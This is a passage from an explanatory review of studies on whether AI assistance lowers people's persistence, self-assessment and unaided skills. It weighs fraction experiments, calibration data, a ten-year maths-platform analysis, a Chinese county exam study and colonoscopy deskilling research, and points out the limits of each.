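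In Experiment 2, everyone first did three easy problems without help, and Liu and colleagues dropped people who got none of them right. This time the exclusions removed 41 people from each group. The effect on the solve rate was much smaller than in Experiment 1 (a Cohen's d of −0.20 compared with −0.45). It amounted to one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty. The gap was similar among people who had got all three easy problems right (78 percent compared with 85), so it wasn't confined to people who struggled with fractions.

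The difference in skipping was only three points, and chance would produce one that large about one time in four (P = 0.239). The results are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a modest increase, so they don't rule out an effect of AI on skipping. But the largest and best-designed of the fraction experiments doesn't establish that people gave up more often.

The best evidence that people gave up sooner comes from the reading experiment, where the effect on skipping was 0.42, which chance would rarely produce. But the 85 people in the AI group skipped only about 20 questions in total, compared with two or three in the other group. These counts include answers given in under five seconds, which is too fast to have read the texts. When Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, its skip rate fell from 8 to 6 percent. The groups still differed, but the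 difference depends on a small number of people.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved | Skipped | Change in solve rate since the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
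| Not used | 37 (12%) | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked the assistant for answers solved fewer of the final problems than any other group and skipped more. This fits the idea that passive use causes the harm, but people chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues caution that the pattern isn't necessarily causal.

The results of the 37 non-users are a good reason for that caution. They did 12 points better than the people who had no AI available, even though neither group used any. Choosing not to use the AI wouldn't have taught them fractions, so most of this gap presumably reflects what they were like to begin with. They may have been more diligent or more interested in maths. The groups hadn't differed reliably on the three easy problems, so those problems must not have measured something important. The people who asked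 for answers could have differed in the opposite way. Someone who mainly wants to finish and get paid has a reason to ask for answers while the AI is available and to skip problems once it is gone.

Still, Liu and colleagues assigned access to the AI at random, and the AI group averaged about six points worse, so the AI must have lowered some people's scores. If it made no difference to people who ignored it or only asked for hints, the people who asked for answers would have averaged about 75 percent without it, and it lowered their average by about ten points. But hints may also have helped or harmed people. Liu and colleagues could test this by randomly giving some people an assistant that only provides hints.

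### Other explanations for the drop

Skipping explains at most about half of the drop in AI users' scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and wrong answers explain the rest. Liu and colleagues scored a skip as a wrong answer, but even if the AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the gap would still have been about 8 points instead of 17 in Experiment 1, 3 instead of 6 in Experiment 2, and 6 instead of 13 in Experiment 3. Health Nerd gives skipping a larger role in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?* (2026), arguing that people in the reading experiment did worse almost entirely because they skipped more. Some wrong answers may also reflect a lack of effort, since a bored person can type any number and move on.

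The AI users may have skipped more of the final three problems because they had less practice beforehand, even if they were just as willing to try. Liu and colleagues consider skipping a clear measure of persistence, independent of ability, because a wrong answer carried no penalty. That seems too strong, since most adults rarely divide fractions, and someone who has forgotten how has more reason to skip than someone who has just done it several times. The people without AI had worked through 11 or 12 problems before the final three, and the first of those three was identical to one they had already attempted. Many AI users had only asked for the answer to that earlier problem.

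This makes it hard to tell giving up from lost practice. A better test would move everyone to a kind of problem that neither group had practised, such as a word puzzle after the fractions. If the AI users still gave up sooner, lack of practice couldn't be the reason. The test would also show whether the effect spreads from one task to another, the possibility that makes this explanation more worrying than lost practice. Experiment 3 found a drop in a second subject, reading, but the people tested had used AI for reading, so it didn't show whether the effect spreads. Liu and colleagues still call reduced persistence "a general consequence of AI-assisted problem solving", though elsewhere in the paper they warn against applying the results to all tasks.

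The sudden loss of help may also have annoyed people. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues gave the people without AI a sidebar in Experiments 2 and 3 and took it away before the final problems. But the sidebar contained only worked solutions they had seen or general reading tips, so they had little to miss. Health Nerd suggests that people would also try less hard if researchers gave them calculators and then took them away, and that this wouldn't prove calculators harm our brains. flyingpenguin's *Skinner’s AI* similarly interprets the drop as extinction, the psychological term for the fading of a behaviour once its reward stops. The term fits only loosely, because asking the assistant was the behaviour that was no longer rewarded, and people could still solve fractions as well as before.

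A comparison group that lost a calculator instead of AI would help to explain the effect. If its members gave up just as often, the effect would be real but would have little to do with AI in particular. It might also pass as soon as people stopped being annoyed at losing the tool.

People also had little reason to try hard. They received $2.60 or $3.40 regardless of how well they did, and skipping let them finish sooner. Low stakes alone can't explain the gap, because both groups had the same incentives. They may have widened it, though, since mild irritation is more likely to put people off a task that doesn't matter to them. The Turkish students who had used GPT Base also did worse without it in an exam that counted towards their grades, so performance can drop even when people have something to lose. But lost practice could explain that result without any change in persistence.

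The instructions may also have mattered. In Experiments 2 and 3, Liu and colleagues urged only the people without AI to take their time, and in Experiment 2 they also recommended that this group use pen and paper. By the final problems, the people without AI might have been more patient and already working on paper, while the AI users might not have had pen and paper ready.

Health Nerd also suspects that the people without AI were secretly using ChatGPT in another window and kept doing so. If most of them had been, they should have done about as well as the AI group on the earlier fraction problems, but they did clearly worse. In the reading experiment, the two groups did about equally well until the end, so secret use is harder to rule out there, though the questions may have been easy enough that people didn't need help.

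An open community project, *Persistence Study Results*, is repeating the fraction task and adding a test of motivation. Before starting, some people write advice to someone worried about wrong answers and plan what they will do when a problem feels hard, while others write about something neutral. The project counts skips separately from wrong answers and offers optional extra problems at the end. If a few minutes of planning reduced skipping, that would suggest skipping depends partly on motivation and not just on skill with fractions. The organiser calls the project a demonstration, not a serious replication, and warns that the volunteers are probably unusually motivated.

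### What ten minutes can show

Liu and colleagues presented their study at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, and news coverage emphasised how quickly the effect appeared, with headlines such as Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation*. The experiments show that people can do worse without AI after using it for about ten minutes, but everyone took the test straight away, so the results don't show that anyone's habits changed. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow or shrink with daily use.

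The effect must wear off or level off with continued use. Ten minutes with AI lowered people's scores by six percentage points in Experiment 2. If every further ten minutes lowered them by another six and nobody recovered, a person who started at 77 percent wouldn't be able to solve any of these problems after about two hours. Yet many people have used chatbots for hundreds of hours and can still add fractions. The effect could still leave behind a smaller change that builds up slowly, but a single session can't detect that.

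Some participants had probably used chatbots every day for years and others hardly at all, and random assignment spread both kinds of people across the two groups. The comparison therefore shows the effect of one more session of AI use, not of the years before it. To learn about habits, researchers would have to vary people's AI use over weeks, wait a few days, and then test their persistence on a new task.

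Longer studies have measured other things. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* describes a study of chess training in which on-demand AI help harmed learning, and the effect was still there weeks after the training ended. Irritation at losing the help would have passed by then, but students who had practised less would also play worse, however hard they tried. The interviews are more informative about effort. Students said they knew that overusing the help would hurt their learning, but they clicked for it anyway when they faced a difficult position.

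In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) discusses a randomized trial with 2,379 students at an American university. Access to an AI tutor built into their courses reduced students' activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations and their final grades by 0.37. The students still had the tutor, so they weren't reacting to its removal. They may have become less willing to work through difficult material, or asked the tutor questions they would otherwise have used the website to answer.

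## Misjudging one's own understanding

People who have missed practice can make it up later, but only if they know they missed it. Passive use of AI may keep them from noticing, because reading a fluent answer can make them think they understand the material.

Suppose the second statistics student reads through the chatbot's solution before handing it in. Every step makes sense, so he decides he knows the method. If he had tried the problem first, he would have got stuck choosing a test and known what to study. Žnidarič and colleagues report that, across recent research on AI, instant, fluent answers reduce the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their understanding, especially for novices.

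A student could overestimate how accurate an AI's answer is and hand in its mistakes. He could also overestimate how well he would do without the AI and skip the revision he needs.

### How far confidence exceeds accuracy

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. A simple way to measure it is:

Calibration error = mean confidence − accuracy

Someone who is 80 percent confident on average but gets 60 percent of answers right has a calibration error of +20 points, which means they are overconfident. A negative error means underconfidence.

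Shaw and Nave collected both numbers in Study 1, where the chatbot gave right or wrong answers at random. After the seven puzzles, people rated their overall confidence in their answers from 0 to 100.

| Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 65.3% | 45.8% | about 20 points |
| With the chatbot | 77.0% | about 51% | about 26 points |

People with the chatbot were 11.7 points more confident and about 5.5 points more accurate than people without AI, so their higher accuracy justified nearly half of their extra confidence. People without AI were already overconfident by 20 points, and people with the chatbot were overconfident by about six points more. A confidence rating of 77 may not mean that someone expects to get 77 percent right, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either group's gap between confidence and accuracy.

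The same experiment provides stronger evidence that people weren't keeping track of how well they were doing. By chance, some people got more wrong answers from the chatbot than others. Each additional wrong answer should have lowered a person's score by about 5.6 percentage points (the 39.5-point gap in accuracy divided by seven puzzles). Confidence fell by only about one point per wrong answer, which could have been chance, and the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than three points.

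A low calibration error can also make people seem better at judging their own answers than they are. Someone who is 50 percent confident in every answer and gets half of them right has a calibration error of zero, even though they can't tell which answers are wrong.

### Whether AI makes people more overconfident

In the first experiment of *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study, and estimated that the AI users' bias toward overestimating their scores was about twice as large.

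The second experiment had its own comparison group, and the researchers promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| Group | People | Solved | Thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second experiment, the two groups overestimated themselves by almost the same amount. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates by 3.5, so they had allowed for its help about correctly. The lead researchers' university, Aalto, summarised the research under the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which this experiment doesn't support. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI, mostly for finishing too fast, and only five from the group with it.

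Fernandes and colleagues also measured whether people knew which of their answers were right. When comparing one right and one wrong answer from the same person, they found that people were more confident about the right one 62 percent of the time on average with AI and 61 percent without it, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

It's unclear why Shaw and Nave found extra overconfidence that didn't appear in this experiment. Their participants may have expected the chatbot to be right more than half the time, as GPT-4o was by itself on the law school problems (about 68 percent). If so, better models should reduce this kind of overconfidence. A person who knows nothing about a subject but copies from an AI that is right 97 percent of the time can be 95 percent confident in the answers, and that confidence will be nearly accurate.

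AI may also change who misjudges their own performance. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves much more than the strongest do, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found a weaker effect among people using ChatGPT, probably partly because it brought most of them to similar scores. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI weakens the link between how well people perform and how well they think they perform, rather than simply strengthening the Dunning–Kruger effect.

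Knowing about AI didn't seem to protect people from overestimating their scores. In both experiments, those who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated slightly more. But they rated their own knowledge, so they may have been people who rate themselves highly in general.

### Overconfidence in the answer or in oneself

People may overrate the work they do with ChatGPT without becoming more confident in what they could do alone. In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many of the 20 problems they could solve without AI. The average estimate was 11.64 before the session with ChatGPT and 11.61 afterwards. Both figures are probably too high, since people working without AI solved fewer than ten on average.

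People did overrate ChatGPT. Afterwards, they thought it would have solved nearly 18 of the 20 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. (A few must have entered numbers above 20, but the average was also about 18 in the parts of the sample with no sign of this.) Someone who believes that an AI gets 18 out of 20 and copies its answers will naturally expect to score about 17, which is a mistake more about the AI than about themselves.

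These people never had to try the problems alone, and some may have just repeated their earlier guess. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test with 704 adults in the United Kingdom. People practised ten fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant that gave full answers only when asked. They then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve unaided, and tried them.

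During practice, people with a plain assistant got 77 percent right, compared with 68 percent for those without AI. People in every group underestimated their test scores, and the groups didn't differ reliably in how far off they were. So those with the assistant didn't seem to mistake its work for their own ability, which should have led them to predict too high a score.

This is good evidence against the idea that all use of AI inflates people's view of themselves. It is weaker evidence about passive use, because people with the plain assistant asked for the full answer on only 18 percent of the problems. They also knew that a test without AI was coming, and most adults have some idea of how good they are at fractions. A beginner reading about an unfamiliar subject has much less basis for judging how well they understand it.

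*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments in which 176 students at a German university spent 45 minutes learning to program in Python. Nearly all were new to the language or beginners. About half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot running GPT-3.5. Everyone took a 20-question test before and after, without AI, and then rated how much they had learned on a five-point scale.

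Access to the chatbot had no clear effect on how much students learned overall. But among students whose scores had improved equally, those with the chatbot rated their learning 0.34 points higher. Ratings rose by about 0.15 points for each additional question of actual improvement, so students with the chatbot felt as if they had gained about two more questions than they had, when the average gain was about five. This happened even though they had just finished the second test, which confirmed each correct answer as they went along.

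The result is fragile, however, because the analysis was exploratory, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 23, and the true effect could be close to zero. The rating is also vague. A student might say she learned a lot because she enjoyed the session or got through more of the course, and she might also have learned something the test left out. Maier and colleagues asked for a specific number on a specific test, which leaves less room for such feelings to affect the answer.

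People overrate the work they produce with AI, though not always more than they overrate the work they do without it. It is much less certain whether AI also makes them overrate themselves. The case that it does is strongest for beginners, who have the least basis for judging.

### Whether people stop monitoring themselves

People might stop checking what they know even if they never become overconfident. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave this idea its best-known name, "metacognitive laziness", in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*. They use the term for when people depend on AI to plan, monitor and evaluate for them, and so connect these processes less well to the task.

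In one study, 117 university students had two hours to read about three topics and write an essay in English, their second language. They then had another hour to revise it, for which the researchers randomly gave each student GPT-4, a human writing expert, a set of automated writing checks or no help.

Essays in the ChatGPT group improved by about two points more than those in each of the other three groups. Some of the students using ChatGPT had pasted in its sentences to satisfy the marking scheme. The four groups didn't differ reliably on a test of what they had read or on a test of applying it to healthcare, but with only 25 to 35 students each, they were too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

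The evidence for laziness comes from logs of clicks, keystrokes and page views. Students with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between the chatbot and their essay, while those without help more often returned to the readings and instructions. But the ChatGPT group didn't plan or monitor less often than the group without help, and they opened the instructions and marking scheme more often.

The logs also had a single category for everything students did with the chatbot. A student who asked it whether she had covered all three topics was evaluating her essay, but her question would not have counted as evaluation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no targeted measure of metacognitive laziness.

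In the study by Fan and colleagues, students who used ChatGPT showed no sign of overrating their own competence. On a questionnaire afterwards, they rated it at 2.77 out of 5, and the group without help rated theirs at 2.78. The ChatGPT group produced better essays but did not show clearly better knowledge, and laziness is one of several possible reasons.

A better test is to prompt people to monitor themselves and see what changes. After each fraction problem, Maier and colleagues showed some participants a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next. These participants could still ask the assistant for anything. Compared with people who had the plain assistant, they asked for full answers on fewer problems (13 percent instead of 18) and did better on the unaided test (67 percent instead of 62). The messages had similar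 effects on people who also earned points for doing more of the work themselves, but the points had no clear effect.

If people had already been weighing the lost practice each time they asked for an answer, the messages should have made little difference. But the messages may have worked by making people feel watched or slightly guilty. The predictions fit that explanation, because people without the messages weren't overconfident about the test. Still, those people may have known roughly how good they were and not thought about practice while a quick answer was available.

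### Illusions of understanding in science

Experts may misjudge their understanding too. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less.

One illusion they describe concerns depth. A biologist whose model accurately predicts which proteins will bind to each other may feel that she understands why they do. Another illusion concerns breadth. If a field turns to questions that AI tools handle well, its members may believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools.

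The illusion of depth is the student's mistake at a more advanced level. Researchers could test for it similarly, by asking the biologist to explain the binding or predict a new case without the model. The illusion of breadth is harder to detect, because each scientist could be perfectly calibrated about her own results while the field neglected something important.

Messeri and Crockett make an argument but do not test it with an experiment. Scientists also have some protection that students lack, because colleagues try to reproduce their results and a wrong explanation may eventually fail in the laboratory. That protection is weaker if the colleagues use the same tools and share the same blind spots. One could also object that a scientist who needs a reliable prediction to choose a drug may not need to understand it, just as most people who use statistics have never proved the theorems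 behind them.

### Why users may not report the harm

Some students notice when AI has kept them from learning. In Lehmann and colleagues' second experiment, two students wrote that they hadn't learned anything because they had relied on the chatbot too much. But *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) warns that features such as immediate answers and smooth conversation can raise students' ratings of an AI tutor while removing the struggle that helps them learn. The warning is based on older research about how badly students judge their own learning, but it is consistent with the higher ratings that Lehmann and colleagues found.

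People can also underestimate their own understanding. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study expected to do worse on the test than they did, and someone who tends to make this mistake might blame AI for a loss of understanding that never happened.

Even people who know their own abilities well can't easily tell whether AI has harmed their thinking, because they don't know how they would have done without it. According to Maier and colleagues, the Turkish students who practised with GPT Base didn't recognise that their performance had suffered. To do so, they would have had to know how well they would have done with only their textbooks and notes. Asking people whether AI has weakened their thinking therefore can't replace testing them without it and comparing them with similar people who didn't use it.

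## Whether the losses build up over years

Most of the trials described so far lasted between ten minutes and a few weeks. Evidence on longer periods comes mainly from school and hospital records. Researchers using these records usually can't decide who uses AI, so they have to find another way to rule out other causes.

### Three kinds of loss

A person can do badly without AI because they have just lost access to it and are annoyed or out of rhythm, and they may recover by the next morning. A student who has always had AI solve her equations may never have learned to solve them. A translator who used to write her own drafts may have lost that ability through lack of practice, which is called deskilling.

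Researchers can rule out a short-lived drop in performance by waiting a few days before the test. To detect deskilling, they need to know how well people could do the task before they started using AI. A student who has AI solve equations before she learns to solve them herself has no earlier score showing she had the skill, and her scores may even keep rising. Researchers can detect her loss only by comparing her with similar students who solved the equations themselves.

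### From one shortcut to a habit

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) distinguish students who use AI to get past one hard problem from those who use it so routinely that they become unwilling to think hard in any of their courses. They surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about their trust in AI, how much they used it and how they approached their coursework.

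Students who used AI more reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand why things work. A student whose reported use was one standard deviation higher than another's tended to score 0.66 standard deviations lower on reported reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. Neither experience with AI nor more years of study seemed to protect students.

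This is weak evidence that routine use changes people's habits, because each student answered the survey only once. A student who never cared why a method works has more reason to hand her coursework to AI, so the habits may have come before the AI use. The students also rated their own thinking, which people often misjudge. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, and call for studies that follow students over time.

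### Ten years of maths problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.2 million learning interactions on ALEKS, an online maths platform, from mid-2015 to the third quarter of 2025. The students ranged from Grade 5 (about age ten) to college. The publisher McGraw Hill owns ALEKS and employs four of the researchers.

The researchers couldn't see whether a student had a chatbot open, so they compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graphing problems are harder to give to a chatbot, because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students had become less patient or worse at maths, that should have affected both kinds of problem. Economists call this approach difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with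 the change in another.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graphing problems. Over eleven quarters, that relative time fell by 31 percent in high school, 27 percent in college and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. Before the release, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems by the same comparison. If that trend would have continued without ChatGPT, the high school and college figures understate the change.

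A second dataset came from a test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. Across 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students became about 12 percent faster on word problems relative to graphing problems. Supervised students didn't change, so students hadn't generally become quicker at word problems.

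To measure learning, Rismanchian and colleagues studied students who retook the placement test after a chance to practise on the platform. The software chooses most questions to suit the student, which would distort the comparison, so the researchers used only questions it had assigned at random. That left 6,698 answers from supervised tests and 3,223 from unsupervised ones. Relative to graphing problems, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent on supervised tests and rose by 85 percent on unsupervised ones.

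FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that supervised students went from about 80 percent correct to about 60 percent, and describes this as a fall of roughly 25 percent in the odds. These figures are inconsistent. Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so at 80 percent correct the odds are 4 to 1. Reducing them by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75 percent correct. A fall to 60 percent correct would reduce the odds by more than 60 percent. The mistake may have arisen because 60 is a quarter less than 80.

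Even the paper's own estimate, the 25 percent fall in the odds, is imprecise. The plausible range is a fall of 2 to 44 percent. Students who would otherwise have got 80 percent right would score between 69 and just under 80 percent.

The comparison with graphing problems rules out many other explanations, including a general decline in maths ability and platform changes that affected both kinds of problem. Rismanchian and colleagues also say they can't identify any explanation except AI that predicts the whole pattern, including the opposite results on supervised and unsupervised tests. But those opposite results could have two separate causes. Students who ask AI for answers during an unsupervised test will score higher whether or not anyone has learned less. The supervised scores could have fallen for another reason, such as weaker reading, which would make word problems harder but might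 barely affect graphing.

The pandemic is one possible cause of weaker reading. Removing the quarters from early 2020 to mid-2021 hardly changed the results, but the remaining data still include students whose schooling the pandemic disrupted. Someone who started college at 18 in 2025, for example, was about 13 when schools closed. The test records also begin in mid-2020, so there are no pre-pandemic scores for comparison.

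The records also don't show that any one student's loss grew. Students gradually spent less time on word problems, but different students used the platform each year, and more of them may have been using AI. For the supervised scores, a model with a single drop after ChatGPT's release fits almost as well as one in which the loss grows every quarter. The placement data cover different students from those whose study time the researchers measured, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice later did badly.

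### 27,000 students in one Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, followed 26,811 individual students for up to 30 months. They were in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China and made up about 90 percent of all those enrolled there. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI. About 80 percent had used it by then.

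Strömberg and colleagues compared each user's results with those from the month before they started using AI, then compared that change with the change over the same period among students who never used it.

| Outcome | Change among AI users | Time to full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | About six months |
| Time per homework assignment | −30% (from 64 minutes to 45) | About six months |
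| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | About six months |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | About two years |
| College entrance exam | −18% | About two years |

Score percentages are relative to the average score of students who weren't using AI at the time. The entrance exam figures apply only to students who had used AI for at least two years. Across all users, entrance exam scores were about 7 percent lower, because most had started more recently.

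Strömberg and colleagues explain the delay by what the exams cover. Monthly exams test recent lessons, while entrance exams test several years of work. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of that material without it. If this is right, the loss can build up without students forgetting anything, because each term adds material they never properly learned. If AI had also quickly eroded what students already knew, recent users should have done worse on the entrance exams than they did.

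This is the best evidence that losses build up over years, but the two-year pattern comes from comparing students who started using AI at different times, not from watching the same students' scores fall. Each student took only one or two of the entrance exams. The earlier starters could have been different kinds of student, though they don't seem to have been weaker to begin with. On the monthly exams in June 2025, the loss had already reached its full size among students who had used AI for about six months.

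Losses on the monthly exams didn't keep growing. Strömberg and colleagues separately followed students who said they had started using AI in October 2022. These students' loss shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent in June 2025, even though they had been using AI for longer. The students or their teachers may have adapted.

The October 2022 date is hard to explain. ChatGPT didn't come out until the following month, and Doubao, one of the most popular tools among these students, came out in August 2023. Some students may have used earlier systems, but those were less capable, so it would be odd if they had done the most harm. If the students misremembered the date and started later, their scores shouldn't have fallen so far by early 2023. Teachers had told students to check their account registration dates, but nobody knows how many did. These doubts about start dates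 matter for the two-year results, which depend on people who said they had started by June 2023, when few students used AI.

The losses are also surprisingly large. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average user would have done worse than about 92 percent of non-users. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the drop "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research.

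Strömberg and colleagues point out that Bastani and colleagues found a similar fall of 17 percent with GPT Base in Turkey. But that fall was only 0.19 standard deviations. The Chinese loss is larger in standard deviations partly because it is averaged across seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less from student to student than scores in one subject do. In maths alone, the Chinese loss was 0.84 standard deviations, still more than four times the Turkish one.

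Spending less time on homework can't easily explain a loss of that size. Students saved two to three hours a week, only 5 or 6 percent of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an especially effective way to learn, and that students who outsource it may also outsource other schoolwork and get less out of lessons.

The pattern of use fits the argument about passive use. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished their homework in under 50 minutes on average, faster than the fastest non-users. They scored high on homework but very low on exams. Students who reported using AI for an hour or less a week lost about 5 percent on monthly exams, compared with 30 percent for those who used it for five hours or more.

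Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Strömberg and colleagues take this as a sign that AI doesn't make study time less productive. AI may still have harmed these students, since some of them might have studied for longer without it. According to *the 50 percent problem*, an essay that quotes an email from Strömberg, only four students spent more than 65 minutes once they had used AI for more than five months.

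The design deals well with several other possible causes. The pandemic and changes in teaching would have affected both users and non-users in the same schools. Before they started using AI, users had almost the same scores as students who never used it, and their scores followed the same trend, so simple self-selection is unlikely to explain the gap. Teachers might have changed their own exams as more students used AI, but the loss was about the same on countywide exams.

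Events that happen just as a student starts using AI are harder to rule out as a cause of lower scores. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents move away for work. She might start using AI because nobody is there to help with homework, and do worse at school because her parents are gone. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI ever had their scores fall by more than 20 percent over six months. Such events therefore probably explain little of the loss, as Demombynes accepts. The entrance exam results are less secure because the researchers couldn't check whether users and non-users had followed the same trend beforehand.

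### Doctors who already had the skill

The results from students are mostly about things they were still learning. Research on deskilling needs people who were already good at something, such as the doctors in a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI in that study analyzed the video and marked possible polyps on the screen, so it did part of the searching. It wasn't generative and didn't write or explain anything.

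Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the day. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

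The share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 percent of 795 to 22.4 percent of 648, or about one fewer patient in every 17. If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a hundred. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills after using AI.

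The same doctors did both sets of examinations, so the result can't simply come from weaker doctors replacing stronger ones. But the patients were different. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons the records didn't capture, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

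Results with the AI switched on add to this doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below their rate before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which this kind of AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had become much worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers also found no clear change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination, although these were rare.

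Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without it. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively when there are no boxes. The effect could pass once the doctor stops using the AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that didn't require laboratory results.

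| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did reliably worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp, compared with the 31 percent that Budzyń and colleagues estimated for adenomas. A lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study is therefore unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. But the AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors find more polyps while they had it. If they mostly ignored it, we would expect them to lose little skill from using it.

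The less experienced doctors are more relevant to the worry that people never learn a skill. They found more polyps with AI. Their rate afterwards was still higher than before AI, but that remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. About 17 months passed between their average examination before AI and their average one after it, so ordinary experience could have improved their skills and hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

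A smaller study suggests that this kind of AI can even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared six doctors' later work and reports that those trained with AI did better than those trained conventionally. With so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. But a trainee could plausibly learn from having polyps pointed out to her, because she sees what she would have missed and still has to judge whether it is a polyp.

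## Which losses of unaided ability are harms

The Polish colonoscopy study and the Chinese exam results measured what people could do without AI. Neither can show that doing worse without AI harms anyone, because that depends on whether people need to manage without it. The fifth premise in the argument for concern is that unaided ability still matters, and some philosophers and AI users have good reasons to doubt it.

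### The case that unaided ability matters little

An adult who divides 4,116 by 12 on her phone is probably slower at long division than her grandmother was. This does her almost no harm, since she gets the answer sooner and makes fewer mistakes. If losing long division is harmless, losing the ability to draft a report or write a program may be harmless too.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, go further and argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street, while Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory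 does for her.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing people without AI seems unfair. Otto would do badly without his notebook, but Inga would also do badly without part of her brain. One could object that the real mind consists only of what people can use anywhere. Clark and Chalmers reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed, and that brains also fail at times, such as when people are asleep or drunk. Many people now carry a chatbot everywhere, as Otto carries his notebook.

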